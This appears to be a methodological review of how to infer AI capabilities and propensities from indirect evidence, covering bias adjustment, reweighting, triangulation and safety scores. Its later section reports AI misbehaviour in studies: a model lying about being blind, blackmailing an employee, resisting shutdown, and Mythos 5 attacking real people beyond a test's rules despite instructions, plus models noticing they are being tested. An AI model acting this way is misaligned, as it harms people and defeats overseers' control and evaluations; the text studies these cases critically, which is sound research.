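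Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed an extreme case in *Typed Decision Models*. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that chooses between options supplied by the user and generates no text. Within nine days, researchers had posted 28 papers on models of this kind, 22 of which tested Jev, in essentially the same version. Those 22 papers cover many tasks, from coding crash reports to judging other models' answers, so they provide a fair amount of evidence about Jev, but little more than a single case would about this type of model in general. Tang and Zheng reported counts, stating how many papers each was out of, and did not pool the results.

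### Adjusting each result for its flaws

A GRADE rating shows how much a reviewer trusts a result, but not how far the result is likely to be from the right answer. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) presents a method that quantifies this judgement and includes it in the meta-analysis.

The reviewer first defines the target question, then briefly describes what each study would have looked like if the researchers had carried out their plan perfectly. Differences between the real study and this ideal version are internal biases. Differences between the ideal version and the target question are external biases, which are the same as indirectness. In a test of coding agents, undetected cheating would be an internal bias, and using self-contained tasks instead of work on an existing code base would be an external one.

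Several assessors then independently estimate the size of each bias. Each gives a range that they consider twice as likely to contain the true bias as not, which is roughly one standard deviation on either side of the expected value. The analyst subtracts the expected bias from the result and adds the variance of the bias to the result's variance.

Suppose a study reports an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and the assessors expect a bias of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The adjusted effect is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.30²), or about 0.32. The variance rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the study's weight falls tenfold in an analysis with no other between-study variance. A study with the same flaws but a hundred times as many participants would get only slightly more weight, because its standard error would be 0.01 before adjustment but still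 about 0.30 after.

If the 0.50 were a success rate, the adjusted 95% interval would run from −0.32 to 0.92, and a success rate can't be negative. The analyst should therefore convert success rates to log-odds before adjusting them.

Turner and colleagues tried the method on studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) had found 11 relevant studies, but based its advice mainly on the two that best matched its question. Those two gave an odds ratio of 0.37, a 63% reduction in the odds of developing antibodies. Turner and colleagues used eight of the 11. Two of the three they dropped had reused another study's comparison group, so they were not independent of it.

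Without adjustment, the eight studies gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, it was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The adjustment barely changed the estimate but almost tripled its variance. The two studies that NICE relied on changed the most, because they had looked the most precise before it.

The estimated between-study variance fell to zero partly because the adjusted results were so uncertain that even larger differences between them could have been due to chance. The zero estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the assessors had explained all the disagreement between the studies.

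The method can also exclude a study without a separate rule. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* describes assessors who wanted to know about children. An assessor who considered a study of adults irrelevant could give it a range so wide that it would have effectively no weight.

### Whether the adjustments are too subjective

The assessors' numbers are opinions, so a reviewer could adjust away a result they dislike. Turner and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives involve stronger judgements, because excluding a study treats it as worthless and including it unadjusted assumes it has no bias. Their method makes the judgements visible, so critics can replace them and rerun the analysis. When Turner and colleagues ran it separately with each of the four assessors' opinions, the odds ratios were 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31, all favouring the injection. But the assessors were the paper's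 authors, so the similarity may partly reflect their shared views.

This reply shows that the judgements can be open to criticism, but not that they are accurate. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020) tested their accuracy in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*. They used a statistical model to find pairs of trials with very different estimated biases, and asked six experts which trial in each pair was more biased. In 68% of judgements, the experts said the two were equally biased. When they chose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time on blinding and on whether doctors could predict which treatment the next patient would get, but only 56% of the time on missing data, little better than chance. The experts had only summaries of the trials, and nobody knew the true biases, so the model may sometimes have been wrong.

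Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, propose combining experts' opinions with data on how much similar flaws have biased other trials. Reviewers of AI evaluations could also start from measured effects, such as the drop in an agent's success rate when people judge its work as a whole. Such data rarely exist for every mismatch, and where they don't, it helps to report how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and the target question requires at least 50%, the answer changes only if the test overstates success on real projects by more than 20 percentage points. Readers can then decide whether that is likely.

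### Summarising without a pooled estimate

Sometimes the results are too different for any average to make sense. *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) lists nine items that a review should report in that case. They include how the reviewers grouped the studies and why, which common measure they used, how they combined the results, and which results they prioritised. The guideline exists because reviewers who don't pool results often describe the studies one by one and then state a conclusion without explaining how they reached it.

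If the studies report effect sizes, the reviewer can give their median and range. If they don't, the reviewer can count effect directions, or how many results favour each side, whether or not they are statistically significant. With ten independent results, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Such a split shows that there is probably an effect, but not how large it is. The calculation assumes independence, so nine favourable results from a single model family would be much less convincing.

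*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) takes a more qualitative approach in its review of 373 studies of how people evaluate language models and test their safety. It doesn't pool results, because the studies used incompatible benchmarks, attacks and judges. For each claim, it checks whether several studies supported it under comparable conditions, whether later work contradicted it, and which features of the tests could explain any disagreement. This is less precise than a pooled estimate, but it avoids giving a number for an undefined quantity.

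The four reports on the 40-hour question from the earlier ratings need this kind of treatment. Two suggest the answer is no, one suggests yes, and one is compatible with either. A count of two against one would mean little, because the reports differ so much in what they measured and how directly they address the question.

### Why counting significant results misleads

When studies are small, it is a mistake to count how many found a statistically significant effect and go with the majority. Suppose two models would succeed on 50% and 60% of tasks in the long run, and an evaluator tries each on a separate set of 100 tasks. The study's power, meaning its chance of detecting this difference as statistically significant, is only about 30%, so most such studies would find no significant difference.

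The table assumes that every study has 30% power and is independent of the others.

| Number of studies | Chance that most are significant | Chance that their pooled result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 89% |
| 11 | 8% | Over 99% |
| 21 | 3% | Over 99% |

Counting significant results gives the wrong answer 84% of the time with five studies and 97% of the time with 21, because the share of significant results gets closer to 30% as studies accumulate. Pooling the same studies finds the effect almost every time. Counting the directions of the results also works much better here, since each study has about a 92% chance of finding the right direction.

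A test can also show no difference between models because it is too easy. Tang and Zheng found several papers in which Jev matched larger models on tests where nearly every strong model scored almost perfectly. In one, Jev and several other models all got 100 out of 100. Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14.6 points on one harder set of judging tasks and by 19.8 on another. Someone who counted ties and losses would treat the easy tests as evidence that the models were equally good.

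Even if counting significant results were a good idea, a reviewer often couldn't do it. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that tested a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the finding by Bean and colleagues that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Two syntheses of papers written for other purposes

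Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked whether people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone. Few of the experiments they used set out to answer this, but all of them reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They collected 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and used a multilevel model because experiments often contributed more than one effect.

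On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. So the AI usually helped people, but often not enough for them to match the AI alone.

The average obscures a large difference between two cases. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54. A manager who knew which was better at a task would learn more from the relevant figure than from the average. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because whichever side scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck.

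These findings come from an earlier period of AI. Many of the systems were classifiers that gave a person a recommendation, and only about a tenth of the effects came from tasks in which people created something, such as text or images. In a later study that fits the pattern, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents often needed human help with several-hour tasks, so people may still add something that the agents lack on such work.

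*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studied when it helps to ask a model to reason step by step. Park and colleagues later used this manual review to check their automated database. The review took 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that reported scores both with and without a step-by-step prompt, usually while studying something else. The prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with the prompt and 56.1% without it.

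They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same pattern. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost all of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer. These tests make the conclusion more convincing than the synthesis alone would, because the published comparisons may have favoured tasks on which researchers expected the prompt to work.

Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, so asking them to reason adds less. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), asking for reasoning raised the scores of two such models on hard science questions by only about 3 points, while the answers took considerably longer. The amount of reasoning still matters, including outside mathematics. For example, with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3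 at maximum effort than at low effort. The 2024 review measured the effect of a prompt on models without this training, so it can't show how much reasoning a 40-hour project needs.

### A safety score made from unlike parts

In a separate exercise, Ulurmak and Kurban used system cards, public safety reports and independent tests to score ten models from 0 to 1 on seven indicators, one of which was capability. The overall safety score is the unweighted average of the other six: resistance to a single attempt to make the model misbehave, resistance to 100 attempts, avoidance of sycophancy, privacy, transparency and openness to audits. They present the exercise as an illustration and warn against using it to rank models.

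The first four safety indicators describe what a model does, and the last two describe what its developer discloses. Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 differ little on the first four but a lot on the last two.

| Average score | Gemini 3 | Mistral Large 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four indicators of behaviour | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.04 |
| Two indicators of disclosure | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| All six | 0.687 | 0.547 | 0.14 |

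About four-fifths of the gap in the overall score comes from disclosure. Disclosure is worth measuring, but someone who reads the overall score as a measure of behaviour would think the models behave much more differently than the evidence suggests.

Equally weighted indicators don't affect the ranking equally, because an indicator on which the models' scores differ widely changes the order more than one on which they are close. Openness to audits ranges from 0.33 to 1.00 across the ten models, while resistance to a single attack ranges only from 0.70 to 0.95. The average also hides differences that would matter to particular users. Mistral scores 0.48 for resisting 100 attacks and Gemini 0.35, so a company worried about persistent attackers might prefer Mistral despite its lower overall score.

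It would need better evidence first, because the paper is inconsistent about which scores are estimates. The table of scores marks 13 of the 70 values as estimated. A second table, which gives the values' sources, marks 27, including eight models' scores for resistance to 100 attacks (Gemini and Mistral are among the eight). Ulurmak and Kurban say the two sets of labels mean different things, since some values combine reported and estimated parts. That could explain the discrepancy in the capability scores, but not in the scores for 100 attacks, which the second table labels simply as estimated.

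A reviewer can't reliably calculate the missing values from single-attack results either. Claude Opus 4.5's reported scores are 0.95 for one attack and 0.37 for 100. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would withstand all 100 less than 1% of the time. Either the attacks tend to succeed or fail together, or the two scores come from different kinds of test.

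## When an inference from indirect evidence holds

After rating and summarising the results, a reviewer still needs an argument that connects them to the target question. Most arguments from indirect evidence take one of six forms: a single success, a bias of known direction, reasoning from parts to wholes, reweighting, a shared mechanism, and agreement between dissimilar sources. Each form relies on different premises and supports different claims.

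### A single success

One success shows that an agent can do a task of a given kind if the task was of that kind, the success was genuine, and luck is an unlikely explanation. A correct answer to a four-option question shows very little because a guess is right a quarter of the time, but nobody produces a large working program by guessing. *MirrorCode* provides evidence of this kind that AI can do some weeks-long coding tasks. If the evidence is sound, failures on other tasks don't refute that claim.

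The argument usually fails because the model achieved less than it seemed to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a well-known story from GPT-4's system card, in which the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. The episode may show that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie, but it doesn't show that the model could find and hire somebody on its own.

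A failure shows only that one attempt with one setup didn't succeed. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, although its score with the Standard harness at low effort suggested that it couldn't solve most of the games. Repeated failures put an upper bound on the success rate, by the rule of three, but only for the setup that failed.

"Can" is also too weak a claim for the 40-hour question, which requires the agent to succeed in at least half of attempts. This matters more when the work is hard to check. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88% chance of producing at least one good result in 20 independent attempts. That is useful if a program can pick out the good result, but much less so if an engineer has to read 20 versions of a week's work.

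### A bias of known direction

A reviewer often knows in which direction a mismatch biases a result, but not by how much. If every mismatch works against a conclusion and the result still supports it, the conclusion holds. This is why patients switching between drugs didn't weaken the finding that sunitinib was better than interferon-alfa in the kidney cancer trials.

The trials give only a minimum for sunitinib's advantage, so they can't show how large it would have been without switching. But Guyatt and colleagues point out that some doctors want to compare sunitinib with a plan to try interferon-alfa first and keep sunitinib in reserve. The trials would be direct evidence for that comparison, because it is close to what they tested.

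Suppose a company gives an agent half its normal budget, withholds the internal documentation, and uses a grader that rejects some good work. If the agent succeeds on 65% of projects, and the confidence interval stays above 50%, it would very probably pass the 50% threshold under normal conditions. If it succeeds on 35%, the company has learned little, because the harsh conditions could explain the failures. A low score supports a negative answer only if the test is easier than normal conditions. This is why OpenAI's figures on tasks of four to eight hours are useful for the 40-hour question.

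The argument fails if even one mismatch runs in the opposite direction, unless the reviewer can show that it is small. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview has mismatches in both directions, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The argument also fails when the direction of a mismatch varies between models, as it did for scaffolds and sycophancy.

### Parts and wholes

If a project requires a step, an agent can't complete the project more often than it completes the step. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If a 40-hour project required one such task, and the same rate applied, the agent would finish the project alone at most 25% of the time, however good it was at everything else.

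This form of argument is common in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can break a claim, such as that a model can't do some harmful task, into smaller claims with evidence for each. Showing that the model can't do one necessary step is enough to show that it can't do the whole task. The argument fails if the model can succeed without doing that step itself. For example, a model that can't write a certain tool may be able to download one, or a person may do the step for it.

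Inferring success on a whole project from success on its parts is much less secure. If a project has ten steps, and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If a project has forty one-hour steps, the agent needs a 98.3% success rate on each step to have a 50% chance of completing the project.

The 35% depends on the steps being independent. At one extreme, the agent might get every step right in 90% of projects and every step wrong in the rest, perhaps because it either understands a code base or doesn't. It would then complete 90% of projects. At the other extreme, the agent could fail exactly one step in each project and complete none. A reviewer who knows only that the agent succeeds at each of the ten steps 90% of the time can therefore conclude only that the overall rate is between 0% and 90%.

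There is some evidence about which case is more realistic. Ho (2025) noted in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the best models of early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a one-hour horizon at 50% would imply about 19 minutes at 80%, which is close to the reported figure. But a mixture of tasks the agent always passes and tasks it always fails could produce similar figures. GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon looked more like such a mixture.

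Recovery from errors also matters. If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, and its chance of completing ten independent steps rises from 35% to 82%. Testing the steps separately can miss this recovery because each test ends before the agent can discover its mistake. Separate tests can also overestimate success because each step starts from a clean, prepared state, whereas in a real project the agent builds on its own earlier work, which may have passed its tests and still be badly designed.

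Ho calls a more extreme version of the argument absurd, that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy because any job divides into seconds. His reason is that dividing the work creates new problems. Each piece depends on information from the others, and when the result is bad, it is hard to tell which piece caused it. Deciding how to divide a project and fitting the pieces together are also steps, which a list of the parts tends to leave out.

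### Reweighting

Sometimes a benchmark contains the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tidy tasks and 30% of messy ones. On a benchmark that is 90% tidy, it will score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%. If the agent succeeds at the same rates on a company's tasks, but only 40% of them are tidy, the company should expect a success rate of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%.

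Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, state the general rule as a transport formula:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*)

P refers to the population in the study and P\* to the target population. The outcome is *y*, do(*x*) means that the researchers assign treatment *x* instead of letting people choose it, and *z* is a category such as an age group. The formula weights the study's effect in each category by how common that category is in the target population. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. They keep the result for each age group and weight the results by New York's age distribution.

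The formula holds only if no unmeasured difference between the two places changes the result within a category. Suppose the benchmark's messy tasks took an hour each, while the company's take a week and the agent succeeds on only 10% of them. Its overall success rate at the company would then be 38%, not the calculated 50%. A reviewer who knew only that both sets of tasks were "messy" wouldn't see the problem.

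Reweighting can also introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers didn't record age and used language skill as a stand-in. If New Yorkers have the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies as it is, and adjusting for language skill would distort it. Similarly, the company's managers might be quicker than the benchmark's designers to call a task messy. If the work were really the same, the original 75% would be the right estimate, and the reviewer would be wrong to lower it to 50%.

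A category also has to describe the task, not the agent's behavior. Whether the agent writes its own tests may predict success well, but the proportion of runs with tests will change with the agent and its instructions, so a reviewer can't take it from the company's past projects. Pearl and Bareinboim give a different formula for variables that the treatment affects, but it requires further assumptions about why those variables differ between the two settings.

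They make these assumptions visible by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every variable whose causes might work differently in the target. Leaving a variable unmarked amounts to claiming that its causes work the same way there. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining from such a diagram whether a valid formula exists. The procedure can't check the diagram, which has to come from knowledge of the subject. Researchers often avoid this step. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

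Finally, the study has to include every category. If a fifth of the company's projects belong to a category missing from the benchmark, and the agent succeeds on half of the others, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The missing category is often the one that matters for the 40-hour question, because a benchmark without week-long tasks gives no success rate for them to reweight.

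### A shared mechanism

Another reason to expect a result to carry over is that the same process produces it in both places. The warfarin argument relied on this, because patients with mechanical valves take the same drug that caused bleeding in the trials. The philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* sets out a method for such arguments called comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the system that is easy to study, then compares them with the target's, concentrating on the stages most likely to differ.

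Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To decide whether rats or mice are the better guide to people, researchers compared how all three process the poison. The early stages were similar, but mice were much better at making the resulting product harmless, and people were more like rats at that stage. This suggested that rats were the better guide, without anyone having to give people aflatoxin to see whether they developed cancer.

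Steel argues that partial knowledge of the target can be enough to judge whether its mechanism is the same. Researchers need to compare only the stages where a difference is likely. Even among these, they can often skip the early ones, because an early difference that affects the outcome should show up at a later stage. This is a reply to the objection that the argument is circular, in that researchers seem to need the same knowledge of the target that they hoped to get from the study. The reply works only if every route to the outcome passes through the stage they compared.

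For an AI agent, the later stages of a software project include the finished change and the engineer's review of it. A company could give an agent a few short jobs in its own code base and see whether engineers accept the results about as often as a benchmark would suggest. If the agent misunderstood the code at the start, the finished change would probably reveal it. This is much cheaper than a large trial of 40-hour projects. But short jobs can't reveal a problem that takes days to develop, such as an early design decision that makes later work harder, so they only test whether the benchmark result holds in a new code base, not whether it holds for longer projects.

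Even the right mechanism may not work without the right conditions, which Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, calls support factors. She often uses class size as an example. An experiment in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes, and California then reduced class sizes across the state in the late 1990s, with disappointing results. California had to find thousands of extra teachers and classrooms quickly, so many of the new teachers were poorly qualified and schools gave up rooms they had used for other things. Tennessee's experiment had relied on having enough good teachers and enough space, but readers could not have learned that from the main result.

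In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI. They write a deployed system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context, including its users and the oversight it works under. For example, two medical assistants could use the same model, but one answers a question about drug interactions immediately and the other first has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies, a difference that can't be found by testing the model alone.

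They also tested three models with four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. One scaffold told the model to help users check its answers. It raised one model to the top score for helping users do this but had no measurable effect on another, so the scaffold needed the right model as a support factor. This is good evidence against assuming that a safeguard will work with a new model because it worked with the last one. Tests of models can still be useful, because a reviewer often knows something about the scaffold and context, and may know whether they raise or lower the result.

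For the 40-hour question, a likely support factor is automatic feedback. An agent that does well on tasks with thorough tests may rely on those tests to find its mistakes, but an employer's old code base may have hardly any. A reviewer can look for such factors by asking what the agent had in the evaluation that it wouldn't have at work.

### Agreement between sources with unrelated biases

Agreement between several sources can be convincing even when no single one is reliable. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) describes triangulation as comparing approaches whose main biases are different and unrelated. If the approaches give the same answer, either the answer is right or several unrelated errors happened to coincide. The method requires researchers to use at least two approaches to the same causal question, identify each one's main biases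 and their likely direction, and consider when and for how long people were exposed to the cause. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

One of their examples is the effect of lower blood pressure on heart disease. Drug trials, long-term studies that follow large groups of people, and studies of genetic variants all found that lower pressure reduced the risk. The reduction was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. The known biases should have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the long-term studies, so they couldn't explain this order, but the length of exposure to lower pressure could. It averaged 4.6 years in the trials, 13.2 years in the long-term studies, and about 55 years in the genetic studies, since people have their genes from conception.

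The method fails when the studies share a bias, even if they look different. Statins reduce cholesterol, and so do certain genetic variants that act on the same biological pathway. If that pathway also affects the heart in some other way, a statin trial and a study of those variants will both give the wrong estimate of cholesterol's effect on the heart. Lawlor and colleagues also don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because errors in the data affect all of them.

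Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% belief that agents can do a certain kind of project, and each of three sources would give a positive result 80% of the time if this were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Three independent positive results raise the probability to 95%. If all three sources share the same error and so always agree, the second and third results add no information, and the probability is only 73%.

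AI reports often share errors in this way. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicted METR's time horizons well, but this agreement is weak evidence about how well AI would work unsupervised in a company, because both measures rely mainly on self-contained tasks that a program can score. If automatic scoring is too generous, both will overstate what AI can do. Adding a leaderboard and a system card that use the same benchmarks wouldn't help, no matter how many organisations had published the scores.

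Company records of how often people step in are useful alongside a time horizon because the two have different errors. The records may make agents look worse than they are, while benchmarks probably make them look better. If both supported the same answer about 40-hour projects, that would be much stronger evidence than a third benchmark, but they currently seem to support different answers.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) explains that researchers usually plan triangulation in advance and choose approaches that complement each other. But a reviewer of published AI reports has to work with whatever reports exist. As with ratings, it helps to list each source's main bias before reading its results.

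### From staged scenarios to a model's dispositions

The hardest of these inferences to justify is from what a model does in an invented scenario to what it tends to do in general. Much of the evidence about scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, comes from such scenarios. A researcher might tell a model that it works for a company, give it a goal, and let it discover an unethical way to reach that goal.

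Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected stories like this without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

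Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, uses vague theories, and attributes intentions too readily. In one study, a model under pressure to meet a goal blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had closed off other ways of meeting the goal. In others, models given conflicting instructions about shutting down sometimes kept running. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in much the same way without alarming anyone.

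A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to attempt. Evidence of capability doesn't establish propensity, just as an actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown that he would hurt anybody offstage. A single incident doesn't establish propensity either. One wrong call by a tennis player might be a mistake, and only a pattern of them would show that the player cheats.

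Researchers whose work the paper criticises have accepted much of this, but reply that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for measuring a tendency, because almost any model will misbehave if told to. One sufficiently sophisticated example may be enough to show a capability. A single violation refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules, however artificial the scenario. The researchers also reject part of the actor comparison, because users mostly deal with a model's default character, and that character's behaviour matters even if the underlying model could play many others.

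The two sides mostly defend different inferences. The reply is right about single successes, but a single success can't establish a tendency, as Summerfield and colleagues argue. The point about the default character is also fair, but it doesn't settle the disputed inference, which is that the character behaves in deployment as it did in the scenario.

*SchemeArena* (2026) separates these questions more carefully than earlier research. It measures what agents do voluntarily apart from what they can do with guidance, and changes one feature of the scenario at a time. This helps with the missing controls. But it tested old models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used another model to simulate the results of the agents' actions.

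The most useful new evidence is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which studied an incident from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. The model had stated that the people were simulated. The investigators restarted the task from a summary of the model's work, simulated everything it did from then on, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

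With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models the investigators compared, six often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

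The incident shows that this kind of behaviour can occur outside an invented scenario and without an instruction to harm anybody, but a single success doesn't show how often it occurs. The incident happened during a cyber test, and the investigators switched off the models' cyber safeguards in their reruns, so neither the incident nor the reruns give a rate for ordinary use.

An argument from the direction of bias is weaker if the model may have recognised the simulation. Every addition to the reruns should have discouraged an attack, and the model attacked anyway. But a model that recognised the reruns as simulations might have attacked because nobody could get hurt. The investigators excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Recognition can also make a model behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the runs they analysed, but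 it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation, partly because some models think so in real use too. This is sensible for deciding what a model might do, but less helpful for estimating how often it misbehaves in real use, because models may suspect a simulation much more often in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests a way to check this. The institute took tasks from its own real use of an AI coding agent and also ran them through the test software. A result may still carry over if the task itself makes the model suspect a test, since the same task should do so in real use, but it may not if the test software causes the suspicion.

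Reweighting isn't yet possible, because we don't know how often models face comparable situations in use. The institute has built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks are, but the rate it finds depends on which scenarios its researchers chose to write.

The investigators had the models' full written reasoning as evidence of the mechanism. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the target was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs where models attacked contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Summerfield and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces the behaviour. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the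 quotations, since they changed the information and recorded what the model did.

Chen and colleagues also found a similar gap between judgement and action in six other models. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods, so a shared error is less likely to explain their agreement than if both had used the same benchmark. However, both studies used artificial situations.

Together, this evidence supports the claim that when Mythos 5 works on long cybersecurity tasks without its normal safeguards, it tends to continue an attack that it would describe as harmful if asked. The evidence doesn't support the claim that Mythos 5 schemes, in the sense of pursuing hidden goals of its own, because the attack served the task the testers had set.

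### Which arguments support which claims

Lee and colleagues classify the claims and arguments in AI safety cases, and expect real cases to fall into several categories at once. A reviewer may find it more practical to start from the verb in the conclusion. In the table, "will" covers claims about future behaviour.

| Claim | Arguments that can support it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do it | One genuine success, or success under harder conditions than the target's | Reading one success as a success rate |
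| The agent cannot do it | Failure at a necessary step, failure under easier conditions, or a fixed limit in the mechanism | Blaming the model for a poor setup |
| The agent usually does it | Reweighting; a bias of known direction, for a minimum or maximum rate; agreement between unlike sources as a check | Ignoring differences within a category |
| Agent A does it more than agent B | A bias that favours B when A still wins; a shared mechanism; agreement between unlike sources | Assuming that a new scaffold affects both agents equally |
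| The agent will do it | Reweighting or a shared mechanism, with separate evidence that the system and its support factors will stay the same | Treating a past rate as a forecast after the system or its conditions have changed |

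## Indirect conclusions compared with later direct tests

Comparing experts' conclusions from indirect evidence with the results of later direct tests helps show how well such arguments work. This comparison is possible for at least two questions about AI: whether it helps novices do laboratory work that a malicious person could misuse, and whether it makes experienced programmers faster. In each case, benchmark scores led many experts to expect a substantial benefit, but a randomised trial in 2025 didn't find one.

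### Two reviews of biological risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed public research on whether AI could help somebody carry out a biological attack. It found four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan. The first, with about ten students, suggested that the models would help, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. The other three had one, and two of them, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit. In the third, Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but not the number of participants. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not seem to pose an immediate risk. They added that planning is an early stage, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

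The first part of this argument is weak because it treats a lack of significant results in small studies as evidence of little or no effect. One company, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies with a comparison group, so those studies may share errors. The point about the later stages is stronger because it doesn't depend on the size of the studies.

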